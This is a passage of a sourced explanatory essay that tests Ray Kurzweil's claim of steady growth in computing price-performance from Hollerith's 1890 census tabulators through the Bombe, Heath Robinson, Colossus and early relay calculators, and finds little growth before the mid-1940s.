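# Did computing power grow steadily from the 1890 census machines to the relay machines of the Second World War?

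## What is claimed about computing since 1890?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published it in 1965, when chips were only a few years old. Some writers hold that it is the latest part of a much older trend. The best known is the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that computing devices "have been consistently multiplying in power (per unit of time)" since the 1890 US census. He lists the calculating machines of that census, "Turing's relay-based 'Robinson' machine" (he mixes up two wartime machines here), the vacuum-tube computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952, the transistor machines of the first space launches, and the personal computer on which he dictated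 the essay.

The claim matters because, if computing kept improving through several changes of technology, it may well go on improving after engineers can no longer shrink the parts of a chip. Kurzweil argues for that conclusion, and the roboticist Hans Moravec drew a similar chart. But the early decades are disputed. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus found little growth before a break around 1944.

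### What Moore said

Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), which is about manufacturing cost. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of semiconductor that carries many electronic components. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper because they share the same material and packaging, but past a certain point so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. At any given date, therefore, a particular number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965 and estimated that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components per chip by 1975. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) notes that he had only a handful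 of data points.

Ten years later the yearly doubling had held, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) Moore analyzed the sources of the growth. Doubling every year since 1959 had produced a rise of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave more of the chip's surface to working components. He thought cleverness could contribute perhaps another factor of four, after which growth would depend only on chip size and line width. He therefore expected the pace to slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

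The popular figure of 18 months appears in neither paper. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who publishes updated versions of Kurzweil's chart, writes in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) that Moore never gave that figure, and calls it a blend of the two forecasts.

### From components to calculations per dollar

Kurzweil calculated how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, in inflation-adjusted dollars, for 49 well-known calculators and computers, and plotted the results by date. Economists would call this a measure of price-performance. He chose it because it applies to both census machines and personal computers, whereas Moore's graph excludes punched-card machines because they have no chips.

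He also defends the new measure, speed per dollar, because it reflects both the number of transistors and the other things that make a computer good value, such as designs that carry out several instructions at once. Jurvetson adds that customers buy speed and storage, and that only people who work for chip companies need to care about transistor counts.

This seems reasonable from a buyer's point of view, but Moore measured a different quantity, and getting from his to the new one takes an extra step. Kurzweil argues that the number of transistors doubles every 24 months, and that the circuits also run twice as fast because electrons have less distance to travel. Together these quadruple computing power in two years, which is the same as doubling it every year. Moore did remark in 1965 that smaller structures can run faster, but he described a doubling only of components.

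Kurzweil sorts the machines into five computing technologies, which he calls paradigms:

1. Electromechanical calculators, such as the punched-card machines of the 1890 and 1900 censuses.
2. Relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Telephone exchanges ran on them, and Kurzweil dates their use in computers to about 1940.
3. Vacuum tubes, which are electronic switches with no moving contacts, and so far faster than relays.
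4. Transistors, which do the same job in a small piece of solid semiconductor.
5. Integrated circuits, from about 1958. Moore's law applies only to these.

On an ordinary chart of these machines, everything but the last few years would lie flat along the bottom. Kurzweil therefore used a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. Each line up the chart multiplies computer power by 100, as he explained in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). Growth at a constant rate makes a straight line. An upward bend means doubling times are getting shorter, and a level line means nothing is improving. The axis also makes errors look small. Jurvetson's version covers a 10^21-fold rise, so a tenfold mistake about one machine moves its dot by less than a twentieth of the chart's height.

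Kurzweil reports that computing speed per unit cost grew at an increasing rate, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Although he starts with the 1890 census, he gives no doubling time for the years before 1910. His figure for 1910 to 1950 is a single average over punched-card machines, relay machines and the first electronic computers.

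### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Its logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in its natural logarithm, is 0.693/T, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If it doubles every three years, this rate is 0.231, or about 23 percent a year. The increase from one year to the next is slightly larger, 26 percent, because growth compounds within the year. In forty years, the quantity doubles 13.3 times and grows by a factor of roughly 10,000.

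| Doubling time | Logarithmic growth rate | Rise in one year | Rise in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 23% | 26% | 10,000-fold |
| 2 years | 35% | 41% | 1 million-fold |
| 18 months | 46% | 59% | 100 million-fold |
| 1 year | 69% | 100% | 1 trillion-fold |

Kurzweil's own texts give incompatible doubling times. In *Turing's Prophecy*, a 1995 talk that he published in 2001, he says the doubling time has been 18 months since the 1890 census. That implies a 100 million-fold rise from 1910 to 1950, whereas his three-year doubling time implies a 10,000-fold rise over the same period.

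A total rise can also be converted into an average doubling time. Jurvetson's 10^21-fold rise over 128 years is about 70 doublings, or an average of one every 22 months. But this average depends only on the first and last figures, so it doesn't show whether progress was steady in between. If price-performance had stood still from 1910 to 1944 and then risen 10,000-fold by 1950, its average doubling time over the forty years would still be three years.

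### Three claims

Writers on the long trend often run together three different claims:

- Machines became faster.
- Price-performance grew exponentially throughout, at a steady or rising rate.
- The record is long enough to justify forecasts.

Hardly anyone doubts that machines became faster, and their speeds alone are enough to show it. But a machine that is a hundred times as fast and costs a hundred times as much has the same price-performance. Showing steady growth in price-performance requires a price for every machine, a common unit of calculation, and enough machines in each decade to rule out a long standstill. Forecasting also requires assuming that whatever drove the growth will continue to drive it.

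Kurzweil's wording moves between speed and speed per dollar. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* he introduces the five technologies as a story of "accelerating price-performance", but the next sentence, about the census, refers to power "per unit of time", which is speed without cost. In the next paragraph he returns to "speed (per unit cost)". In a 2002 talk he describes the same chart as one of "computer power" and gives no dollar figure for the axis. The chart plots calculations per second per $1,000, so a sympathetic reader can supply the missing words.

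That reading does not justify Kurzweil's example in *Turing's Prophecy*. He defines Moore's law as twice the speed and twice the memory "for the same cost". He then gives the British electronic codebreaking machine Colossus, of 1943, as "a dramatic example of Moore's Law", putting it at 1,500 times the speed of the 1940 relay machine he calls Robinson. He gives no price for either machine, so the example is not evidence about price-performance. It is also a poor example of steady growth in speed, because a 1,500-fold rise in three years is about ten and a half doublings, and a doubling time of 18 months allows two. In the same talk he says Moore announced a doubling time of 24 months in the mid-1960s and 18 months a decade later, but Moore's papers give one year and then two.

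He has also changed his mind about the shape of the curve. He described the line as "essentially straight" in *Turing's Prophecy* and as curving upward in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) he spoke of "a smooth progression for 110 years" from the 1890 census, and said the Great Depression and the two world wars had no visible effect on it. In *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he told the radio programme Science Friday that the line was "absolutely straight", but the chart he now described began in 1939.

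The investment firm Bessemer, in *AI escape velocity*, gave the chart's dates as 1939 to 2023, and Kurzweil put the increase at 20 quadrillion-fold. That is about 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 19 months. A constant 19 months is hard to reconcile with doubling times that fell from three years to one. The chart starts in 1939 and includes no census machines, so it cannot support the claim about the decades before the war.

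Kurzweil told Science Friday that he bases most of his predictions on the curve, though in an earlier talk, in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he conceded that his model was no "absolute crystal ball". Jurvetson relies more on the length of the record. He writes that the best assumption for business planning is that the trend will continue for the next 20 years as it has for the past 128. If rapid growth began only in the mid-1940s, the record is some 80 years long and covers two changes of technology, from tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits, rather than the four Kurzweil counts.

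## What could the 1890 census machines do, and how much better were tabulators by 1940?

Kurzweil's record begins with machines invented because census clerks could not keep up with their work. From 1850 the US census recorded each person on a separate line, and clerks in Washington turned the lines into tables by making tally marks on large sheets of paper. They had to go back to the forms for every new table. Ruggles and Magnuson, in *Census Technology, Politics, and Institutional Change, 1790-2020*, describe how the work outgrew the staff, even though it rose from a peak of 438 clerks for the 1870 census to 1,495 for the 1880 one. Many answers still went uncounted. Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on the 1880 census, complained that nobody knew how many Americans were single, married or widowed, although the government had collected the information for all 50 million of them.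 His solution was a tabulator, a machine that reads punched cards and counts or adds the data on them.

### One card through the system

The 1890 census used one card per person. The card measured about 3¼ by 6⅝ inches and had 288 positions for holes, each with a fixed meaning. Hollerith explained the code in *The Electrical Tabulating Machine*, a paper he read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1894. A hole in one place meant a white person, a hole in another meant a black person, and a pair of holes elsewhere gave the occupation.

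A clerk made the holes with a pantograph punch. When the clerk moved a stylus over a template and pressed it down, a punch on the same lever pierced the matching place on the card. The holes identifying the census district were the same for everyone who lived there, so a separate "gang punch" made them in five or six cards at once.

The card then went to the tabulator, which Hollerith described in *An Electric Tabulating System* in 1889. The operator laid the card on a hard rubber plate with a small cup of mercury under each position, then pulled a handle to bring down a set of spring-loaded pins. Wherever the card had a hole, a pin went through and touched the mercury, closing an electric circuit, while the solid parts of the card pushed the other pins back. The current ran through an electromagnet in one of the counters, which moved the hand of a dial forward by one. The machine had forty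 dials, each able to count to 9,999. At the end of a run, the operator copied down the readings and reset the dials to zero.

With only this arrangement, the census could count women and farmers separately, but not women who were farmers. Hollerith used relays to count such combinations. The holes for "native", "white" and "male" each worked a relay, and current reached the counter for native white men only if all three relays had closed. The first machines in Kurzweil's record therefore already used relays for simple logic, although he dates relays to about 1940.

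The same circuits could open one of 24 lids on a sorting box beside the operator, who dropped the card into the open compartment with the right hand and put the next card in the press with the left. Without sorting, a table with 800 columns would have needed 800 counters. An operator who had sorted the cards by age could run each age group through separately and reuse the same few counters. Hollerith could also wire the machine not to count misplaced cards, such as a carpenter's card among the blacksmiths'.

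The machine could only count. It could not subtract, multiply or divide, and Nordhaus notes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that the only addition it could do was to add one. It could count the farmers in a county, for example, but not add up their earnings.

### The government's test

The Census Office chose Hollerith's system after a contest between three methods. The Census Bureau now dates the contest to 1888, but Jordan's *A Survey of Punched Card Development* (1956) places the tests in the summer of 1889 and the judges' report on November 30. Each contestant had to copy the 1880 census records of 10,491 people in four districts of St. Louis and produce tables from the copies. Charles Pidgin, of the Massachusetts labor statistics bureau, copied the records onto cardboard chips of different colors. William Hunt, who had worked on the Massachusetts census, used paper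 slips and colored inks. Both then sorted and counted by hand. The times below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*.

| Stage | Hollerith | His two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the records | 72.5 hours | 100.5 and 144.5 hours |
| Tabulating | 5.5 hours | 44.5 hours (chips) and 55.5 hours (slips) |

Over both stages of the job, Hollerith needed 78 hours and his rivals averaged 172.5, so he was a little more than twice as fast overall. Most histories repeat the result for tabulating alone, where he was eight to ten times as fast, but tabulating was the shorter stage. Punching took up 93 percent of his time, so even an infinitely fast tabulator would have cut his total by only 7 percent.

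The test is somewhat unfair to him because it called for only one set of tables. In the real census, clerks punched a card once and ran it through the tabulators several times, which spread the work of punching over several tables.

Nordhaus divides the 10,491 cards by the five and a half hours and gets 0.53 cards a second, or 32 a minute. The press itself could go faster. This rate is for the whole job, including any time spent reading and resetting the dials, and some cards may have gone through more than once.

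### Daily output and rent

The speed of the 1890 machine depended a good deal on who operated it and for how long. The Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* says an average operator processed about 7,000 cards a day, at least ten times what a clerk could do by hand. At the test rate, 7,000 cards would take less than four hours, so if the working day was seven hours, the average operator worked at about half the test rate, or 17 cards a minute. The record for one day was 19,071 cards by 1891, according to a report from that year quoted by The Computer Church, a website on computing history. The Census Bureau states that an experienced clerk could process 80 cards a minute, but this must describe a short burst, since at that speed the average day's output would have taken only an hour and a half.

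A growth curve could therefore start at 17, 32 or 80 cards a minute for the same machine. Punching was far slower than any of these rates. A clerk with a pantograph punch prepared about 500 cards a day, so it took fourteen clerks to keep one average tabulator supplied with new cards.

According to Ruggles and Magnuson, the Census Office paid Hollerith $230,390 to rent 56 of his machines over four years, or about $1,030 per machine per year. The office expected to save $580,000 in wages, so the rent was about 40 percent of the expected saving. The contract for the 1900 census set the rent at $1,000 a year per tabulator.

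The total rental bill rose to $428,239 for the 1900 census, but the office was now renting 311 tabulators, 20 automatic sorters and 1,021 punches. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*, Hollerith raised his rents to an intolerably high level for that census, but these figures don't support that claim for the tabulators themselves.

The machines Hollerith entered in the contest for the 1900 census were, in Ruggles and Magnuson's words, "virtually unchanged from the ones used in 1890". They still beat the best of Pidgin's new devices by more than two to one. Because the machine was the same and the rent nearly the same, the price-performance of counting people hardly changed in the first decade of Kurzweil's record.

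### What changed between 1900 and 1940

The farm census needed sums of money as well as counts, so Hollerith supplied tabulators that could add. Edward Byrn described the mechanism in *Scientific American* in 1902 (reprinted in Ptak 2014). Each set of adding wheels had nine electromagnets in an arc around it and an arm that swept past them. A hole in the card switched on one magnet, whose position determined when the arm caught the wheel. If the arm caught the wheel at the start of its sweep, the wheel turned nine spaces and so added 9. If the arm caught it only after the fifth magnet, the wheel added 4. Operators averaged a little over 5,000 farm cards a day in June 1901 and later more than 8,000. That was about the same daily output as in 1890, but the machines were now adding amounts instead of just counting.

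Byrn also reported tests of a machine in which an electric motor fed the cards. It processed 87,000 cards in six and a half hours, including forty to fifty minutes for reading the counters, an average of 223 a minute. He cited an estimate that it did at least six times the work of a hand-fed machine. One man loaded the cards and another took readings, and each could look after several machines.

According to Columbia University Computing History's *Hollerith 1890 Census Tabulator and the evolution of the IBM punch card*, between 1902 and 1905 Hollerith developed an automatic feed and a way of reading cards while they moved. The commercial version seems to have been slower than the experimental one, perhaps partly because businesses mostly wanted machines that added. Jordan gives 150 cards a minute with automatic feed, against 50 to 80 by hand.

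The Census Bureau's progress was uneven. Simon North, its director from 1903, thought Hollerith charged exorbitant rents, and after the two men fell out the bureau used Pidgin's slower machines for a while. It opened its own workshop in 1907 and did most of the tabulating for the 1910 census on semi-automatic machines of its own design. It introduced fully automatic machines only after the work had begun.

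Hollerith had wired his early tabulators permanently for a particular job. A plugboard, which resembles a telephone switchboard, let the user change the connections by moving cables. Heide (2009), in *Punched-Card Systems and the Early Information Explosion, 1880-1945*, credits Otto Schäffler in Austria with the first plugboard for punched cards, in 1890. With a plugboard, one tabulator could do the payroll on Monday and the sales figures on Tuesday, though it ran no faster.

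Operators of earlier tabulators had to copy the totals from the counters by hand, which was slow and led to errors. In 1914 William Lasker, of the Powers Accounting Machine Company, built a tabulator that printed them. James Powers had founded the company after leaving the Census Bureau's workshop. The New York Edison Company installed Powers machines for its customers' deposit accounts in 1915. Jordan reports that New York Edison then had its trial balances ready on the first of the month instead of the fifteenth, and saved about half the clerical labor.

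Hollerith's old firm, which was renamed IBM in 1924, did not bring out its own printing tabulator until 1920 or 1921. By then it was in some trouble. The end of the First World War had put many used tabulators on the market, and Jordan writes that the firm's new machines were no different from them. Used machines would not have been such a threat if tabulators had been doubling in value for money every three years.

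In 1928 IBM introduced a card with 80 columns and narrow rectangular holes. Earlier cards had round holes and at most 45 columns. With twelve rows, the new card had 960 positions, more than three times as many as the 1890 census card. Columbia University Computing History also dates IBM's first tabulator that could subtract to 1928, though Jordan lists subtraction among the things punched-card equipment still could not do in 1930. A machine that multiplied figures from a card followed in 1931. In 1932 IBM offered tabulators that printed letters as well as numbers, about eight years after Powers did. In 1936 it introduced the collator, which merged or separated two sets of cards.

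Prices for this period are hard to find because manufacturers leased their machines, and Jordan found an actual rent in only one published account. In 1936 the Merchants National Bank of Boston paid $6,500 a year for two punches, a sorter, and a tabulator with an attachment for punching totals onto new cards. Jordan estimates that the bank would have broken even if the equipment replaced three or four clerks at $40 a week. The bill doesn't price the tabulator separately, so it can't be compared directly with the $1,000 figure from 1900, but it doesn't suggest that rents had collapsed.

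### Desk calculators

Most offices that bought a calculating machine chose one much simpler than a tabulator. Dorr Felt and William Burroughs had designed keyboard adding machines in the mid-1880s, and these sold in large numbers after 1900. In a comparison published by the Burroughs company in 1909 and reproduced by Nordhaus, a clerk on eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine.

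That is a sixfold gain, or about two and a half doublings. Burroughs was selling the machines, so the figure is unlikely to be too low. A buyer also got this gain only once, when switching from pen and paper. The clerk still had to key in every number, so a faster mechanism behind the keys would have made little difference.

The number of machines made grew quickly. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made 6,700 calculating devices in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, a 116-fold rise in twenty years. Output therefore doubled about every three years, which matches Kurzweil's doubling time for 1910 to 1950 only by coincidence. His chart shows price-performance, and making more copies of a machine does not improve that unless the copies get cheaper. If the chart showed the total amount of arithmetic that people did by machine, exponential growth would go back to the 1890s.

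### The growth rate of card speed

Card speeds allow a rough calculation for tabulators. The 1889 test gives 32 cards a minute. A reasonable guess for 1940 is 150 a minute, Jordan's figure for automatic feed. He lists that speed among developments before the First World War, but his year-by-year list of new equipment from 1930 to 1938 includes many new functions and no faster tabulator.

Dividing 150 by 32 gives a 4.7-fold rise. The natural logarithm of 4.7 is 1.55, and spreading this over fifty years gives a logarithmic growth rate of 0.031, or 3.1 percent a year. Dividing 0.693 by 0.031 gives a doubling time of 22 years. Other assumptions change the result, though not by enough to matter:

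| Cards a minute in 1890 | Cards a minute in 1940 | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (experienced clerk) | 150 | 1.3% | 55 years |
| 50 (slowest hand feeding) | 150 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| 32 (1889 test) | 150 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 32 (1889 test) | 450 (a generous guess) | 5.3% | 13 years |

The first two rows are probably the fairest comparison because they use only running speeds, while the test figure includes time for the rest of the job. In any case, nearly all of the increase came in one step, when Hollerith replaced the operator's hand with a motor in the early 1900s. If card speed had doubled every three years from 1910, as Kurzweil's average for price-performance would suggest, it would have risen from the early automatic machines' 150 cards a minute to about 150,000 by 1940.

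Card speed is a crude measure, however, and in some ways it understates how much the machines improved. In 1890 each card moved some dials forward by one. By the 1930s a tabulator could add several large numbers from a card to running totals and print a line on a customer's bill. The savings in labor were also much larger than the increase in speed. Jordan describes a Boston trust company that cut the staff time for a running trial balance of its accounts from 1,000 hours to 60 after installing punched-card machines.

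These extra functions are hard to quantify. If a card in 1940 did twenty times as much useful arithmetic as a card in 1890, and rents had stayed the same, the 4.7-fold gain in speed would bring the total improvement to 94-fold, with a doubling time of more than seven years. That would still be less than half the pace Kurzweil gives for the years after 1910, and it would fit better with the slow growth that Nordhaus found before the mid-1940s.

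Card speed also overstates how much the later machines improved, because it leaves out the time spent punching cards. The key punch of 1901 worked like a one-handed typewriter and replaced the pantograph in most offices, but a person still had to press a key for every figure. Ruggles and Magnuson judge that these manual methods had improved only slightly in half a century. For the 1950 census, the bureau employed nearly 2,000 punch operators for over fourteen months, which cost almost six million dollars.

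## Which wartime machines used relays, and which were Turing's?

After the census machines, the next example in Kurzweil's list is "Turing's relay-based 'Robinson' machine that cracked the Nazi enigma code", which confuses two machines. Alan Turing, a mathematician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, designed the Bombe, which helped to break the German armed forces' Enigma cipher. Robinson came three years later, was mostly other people's work, and attacked a different cipher. Its operators called it Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines. Many writers also wrongly credit Turing with Robinson's successor, Colossus.

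| | Bombe | Heath Robinson | Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Turing, with an important addition by Gordon Welchman | Max Newman's section, with counters by C. E. Wynn-Williams | Thomas Flowers |
| Target | Enigma | Lorenz teleprinter cipher ("Tunny") | Lorenz teleprinter cipher ("Tunny") |
| Main parts | Motor-driven drums and relays | Relays and a couple of dozen vacuum tubes | About 1,600 vacuum tubes, later 2,400 |
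| Speed | 17,576 rotor positions in 10 to 18 minutes | Up to 2,000 characters a second | 5,000 characters a second, later 25,000 |
| In use from | March 1940 | Spring or summer 1943 | February 1944 |

### How a Bombe tested a guess

Pressing a key on an Enigma machine sent current through three rotors, which were wheels with 26 scrambled wires inside, and back by another route to light a lamp for the cipher letter. At least one rotor moved at every key press, which changed the scrambling. A plugboard also swapped ten pairs of letters, both before the current entered the rotors and after it left them. Carter's *The Turing Bombe* gives the number of possible settings as about 1.58 × 10^20. This is the product of 60 ways to choose and order three rotors out of five, 17,576 (26 × 26 × 26) starting positions, and about 150 trillion plugboard arrangements.

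Turing found a way to search without knowing the plugboard, which left only about a million cases. The codebreakers began with a crib, a guess at part of the original message, such as the stock phrase that often opened German test transmissions. They wrote the crib under the intercepted letters and looked for loops. In Carter's example, S stands opposite A at one place in the message, A opposite X at another, X opposite V at a third, and V opposite S at a fourth.

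The plugboard gave each of these letters an unknown partner. But only the partners went through the rotors, so they form a loop of their own that doesn't involve the plugboard. If the partner of S is K, then K must come out as K again after passing through the rotors at all four places.

The Bombe made this test electrically. Each set of three drums on its front copied the wiring of three Enigma rotors, and the operators joined several sets into a loop with 26-way cables. At each position of the drums, the test went like this:

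1. The machine put a voltage on one of 26 wires, which amounted to guessing the partner of S.
2. The current ran through the drums and came out on some wire. If it came out on a different wire from the one it went in on, the guess was false.
3. An extra connection fed the current back in on the new wire, so that each false conclusion became the next guess.
4. On every wire that the current reached, it switched on a relay.

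With the drums in a wrong position, the current usually spread to all 26 wires. It couldn't do so in the right position, because each wire led to exactly one wire and the true partner's wire led back to itself, so current from a false guess couldn't reach it. A false guess switched on at most 25 relays, and a true one switched on only one. The Bombe stopped whenever fewer than 26 were on, and otherwise moved the drums forward one place. The first guess made no difference, so the operators usually chose A.

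The drums did the scrambling, while the relays detected the result and controlled the machine. The National Museum of Computing's *Bombe Description* lists 104 relays for sensing current. Another 26 recorded the position of the fastest drums at each stop, because the drums took time to slow down and the machine then had to go back to the right position.

A single loop let a false guess spread to only some of the wires. The first Bombe therefore needed cribs with at least three loops, and few messages provided them. Gordon Welchman, another mathematician at Bletchley, saw that if the plugboard changes A to F, it always changes F to A as well. His "diagonal board" wired all these pairs together permanently, which gave the current many more paths. The Bombe could then work with one loop and sometimes with none. According to The National Museum of Computing, the first Bombe began operating on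 March 14, 1940, and the first of the Turing-Welchman type followed in August.

Sources differ on how long a full run took. Jackson, in *Bombe Rebuild Machine*, calculates 10.4 minutes from the design, because the middle drums had to move 676 times (26 × 26) at 65 moves a minute. Carter gives about 18 minutes. Jackson's figure assumes an uninterrupted run at the intended speed, so Carter's may be closer to ordinary practice. These times mean the machine tested only 16 to 28 positions a second.

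The Bombe had three banks of drums and could try three rotor orders at once, so one machine needed 20 runs to cover all 60. Those runs would take three and a half hours by Jackson's figure and six by Carter's, excluding setup time. A typical crib also produced about four false stops for each rotor order, and staff had to check every one.

### How Heath Robinson compared two tapes

The German high command sent its most important messages by teleprinter, encrypted with a Lorenz company cipher machine that Bletchley called Tunny. Each character was a pattern of five holes or blanks on paper tape. Copeland explains in *Colossus* that Tunny disguised each character by adding another one, generated by its twelve wheels. The receiving machine added the same character again, which cancelled the first addition.

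In November 1942 William Tutte, a codebreaker at Bletchley, worked out how to find the wheels' starting positions from a faint statistical pattern. Two of the wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so together they had 1,271 possible starting positions. For each one, a codebreaker could compare the wheels' output with the message, after some processing, and count the places where they agreed. The two agreed about half the time by chance, but around 55 percent of the time at the right start. The arithmetic was simple, but Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician who had once taught Turing, estimated that a long message might take several hundred years by hand. He proposed using electronic counters like those the physicist C. E. Wynn-Williams had built before the war to count subatomic particles.

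Turing's part in this was indirect. The processing depended on a step he had introduced in July 1942, which marks where a stream of holes and blanks changes. In an earlier article, *Colossus: Its Origins and Originators* (2004), Copeland adds that Turing persuaded the authorities to build Newman's machine. When its logic circuits gave trouble, Turing also suggested calling in Thomas Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office. Turing and Flowers had already worked together on a relay machine that Turing had asked for, which was meant to decode Enigma messages once a Bombe had found the settings, but Bletchley never used it.

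Robinson ran two loops of paper tape around a tall frame of pulleys. One loop carried the message and the other the output of the wheels. Crypto Museum notes that the wheel tape was one character longer, so every full turn shifted it one place against the message, ready to test the next starting position. Photoelectric cells read the holes, a "combining unit" did the processing, and counters added up the agreements. For a message of 2,000 characters, a wrong position would score about 1,000, typically give or take 22, and the right one about 1,100.

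Copeland gives a top speed of 2,000 characters a second, but Crypto Museum gives 1,000. At the higher speed, each pass of a 10,000-character message took five seconds, and testing all 1,271 positions took an hour and three-quarters. This settled only two of the twelve wheels, which fits Copeland's statement that a single message took several hours.

Robinson's tapes caused most of the trouble. Toothed wheels pulled them along by a row of holes, and as the holes wore and the paper stretched, the two tapes slipped out of step and spoiled the count. Sometimes they tore and flew off the frame in pieces. The website Codes and Ciphers reproduces a list of "intolerable handicaps" from the codebreakers' 1945 history. One was that the tape was read six inches from the wheel that pulled it, so stretching alone could put it out of line. Another was that the machine at first had no printer, and two operators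 had to copy down figures as they flashed past. At first, mistakes in preparing the tapes also kept the machine from getting any results.

The counters were the other weak point. *The Special Fish Report* (Small, 1944) says that gas-filled electronic tubes counted the units 1, 2, 4 and 8, fast relays took over at 16, and ordinary telephone relays counted the thousands. The first relays therefore had to move only once for every sixteen agreements, or at most 125 times a second, instead of the 2,000 that would have been needed without the tubes. Even so, Robinson sometimes gave different scores when the operators ran the same problem twice, and Flowers thought the relays slowed everything down.

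Kurzweil is roughly right to call Robinson relay-based, since relays made up most of the machine. But its speed came from its photocells and small number of tubes.

### Colossus

Flowers didn't think much of Robinson's design. In February 1943 he proposed a machine that would generate the wheel patterns internally with vacuum tubes. Only the message would then need a tape, so there would be no second tape to keep in step with it.

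The plan called for one or two thousand tubes, and people at Bletchley expected them to fail too often, a common view among engineers, who were used to radio sets that people kept switching on and off. Flowers had built telephone equipment with three to four thousand tubes in 1934, so he knew they lasted a long time if left on. Newman continued with Robinson and later ordered a dozen more two-tape machines. Flowers went ahead on his own initiative at the Post Office research station, with its director's support.

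Colossus reached Bletchley on January 18, 1944, and attacked its first message on February 5. Copeland's 2004 article has it there by December 1943, but he later corrected this using Flowers's diary. Colossus read 5,000 characters a second. From June 1944 an improved model handled five streams at once, for an effective speed of 25,000 characters a second. The search that took Robinson an hour and three-quarters would take 42 minutes at the first speed and eight and a half minutes at the second. The 1945 history, in another extract on Codes and Ciphers, mentions that relays were still used in auxiliary circuits that could run more slowly.

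According to that history, "Colossus was entirely the idea of Mr. Flowers." Turing was in the United States when Flowers worked out the design, and Flowers told Copeland that Turing "made no contribution" to it.

These speeds are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that Colossus was 1,500 times as fast as a Robinson of 1940. Robinson dates from 1943, not 1940. The first Colossus read tape two and a half times as fast as Robinson, and the improved model read it twelve and a half times as fast. If Robinson read only 1,000 characters a second, the ratios are five and twenty-five. There was a Bombe in 1940, but it tested rotor positions and did not count agreements on a tape, so the ratio of Colossus's speed to the Bombe's means little.

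The codebreakers' output grew much more than the speed of their machines. *General Report on Tunny* (Michie and Good, 2001), the online edition of the 1945 history, dates the first Robinson's arrival to April 1943, two months before Copeland says it was working. After three months, Newman's section was finding the settings of two or three messages a week. In the last week of March 1945, it found the first group of wheel settings for 358 messages. Output had risen more than a hundredfold, but the staff had also grown, from 28 in September 1943 to 325 in April 1945, so output per person rose about twelvefold. By the end, the section had ten Colossi.

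### Relay machines that did arithmetic

The Bletchley machines searched and counted. Several other machines of the period did ordinary arithmetic with relays, so they are better examples for a chart of calculations per second. *Reckoners* (Ceruzzi, 1983) covers three such projects, which began separately.

The German engineer Konrad Zuse finished his Z2 around 1940. It used relays for arithmetic but had a mechanical memory. His Z3 of 1941 used relays for both arithmetic and memory, and took its instructions from punched film. At Bell Telephone Laboratories in New York, George Stibitz and his colleagues built a series of calculators from telephone relays between 1939 and 1946. The early ones did particular jobs, such as arithmetic with complex numbers, and the last was a general-purpose machine.

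The Mark I of Howard Aiken, a physics instructor at Harvard, was only partly a relay machine. Relays controlled the connections, but a motor turned the wheels that added numbers. The machine, which the public first saw in 1944, used standard parts from IBM's punched-card machines.

*Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (Berkeley, 1949) gives addition speeds for the Mark I and for ENIAC, the electronic calculator that the University of Pennsylvania completed in late 1945. The other times in this table are approximate figures that histories of computing usually quote.

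| Machine | Completed | Arithmetic parts | One addition | One multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuse Z3 | 1941 | Relays | 0.8 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Motor-driven wheels and relays | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Bell general-purpose calculator | 1946 | Relays | 0.3 seconds | 1 second |
| ENIAC | 1945 | Vacuum tubes | 0.0002 seconds | 0.003 seconds |

The multiplication times are hard to compare because the machines worked with numbers of different lengths. The Mark I handled 23 digits and the Z3 only the equivalent of four or five, so the Mark I did far more work in the six seconds it took to multiply.

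The Mark I was hardly faster at addition than the office machines whose parts it used. Tabulators in the years before the First World War read 150 cards a minute, or one every 0.4 seconds, and could add a number from each. Thirty years later, the Mark I took 0.3 seconds per addition, though its numbers were much longer.

These calculators did improve the work between one sum and the next. Ceruzzi describes the arrangement they replaced, in which a person worked with a desk calculator, a list of instructions, and paper for writing down intermediate results. A machine that stored its own results and went on to the next step by itself could run through a long problem without that person. Berkeley thought such machines did "the work of hundreds of human beings for the wages of a dozen", which would be at least a sixteenfold saving in wages, not counting the price of the machine.

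The great jump in speed came with vacuum tubes. ENIAC did 5,000 additions a second, about 1,500 times as many as the Mark I. Kurzweil gives the same ratio for Colossus and Robinson, but ENIAC and the Mark I would have supported his case much better, at least on speed.

### The firm that built the Bombes

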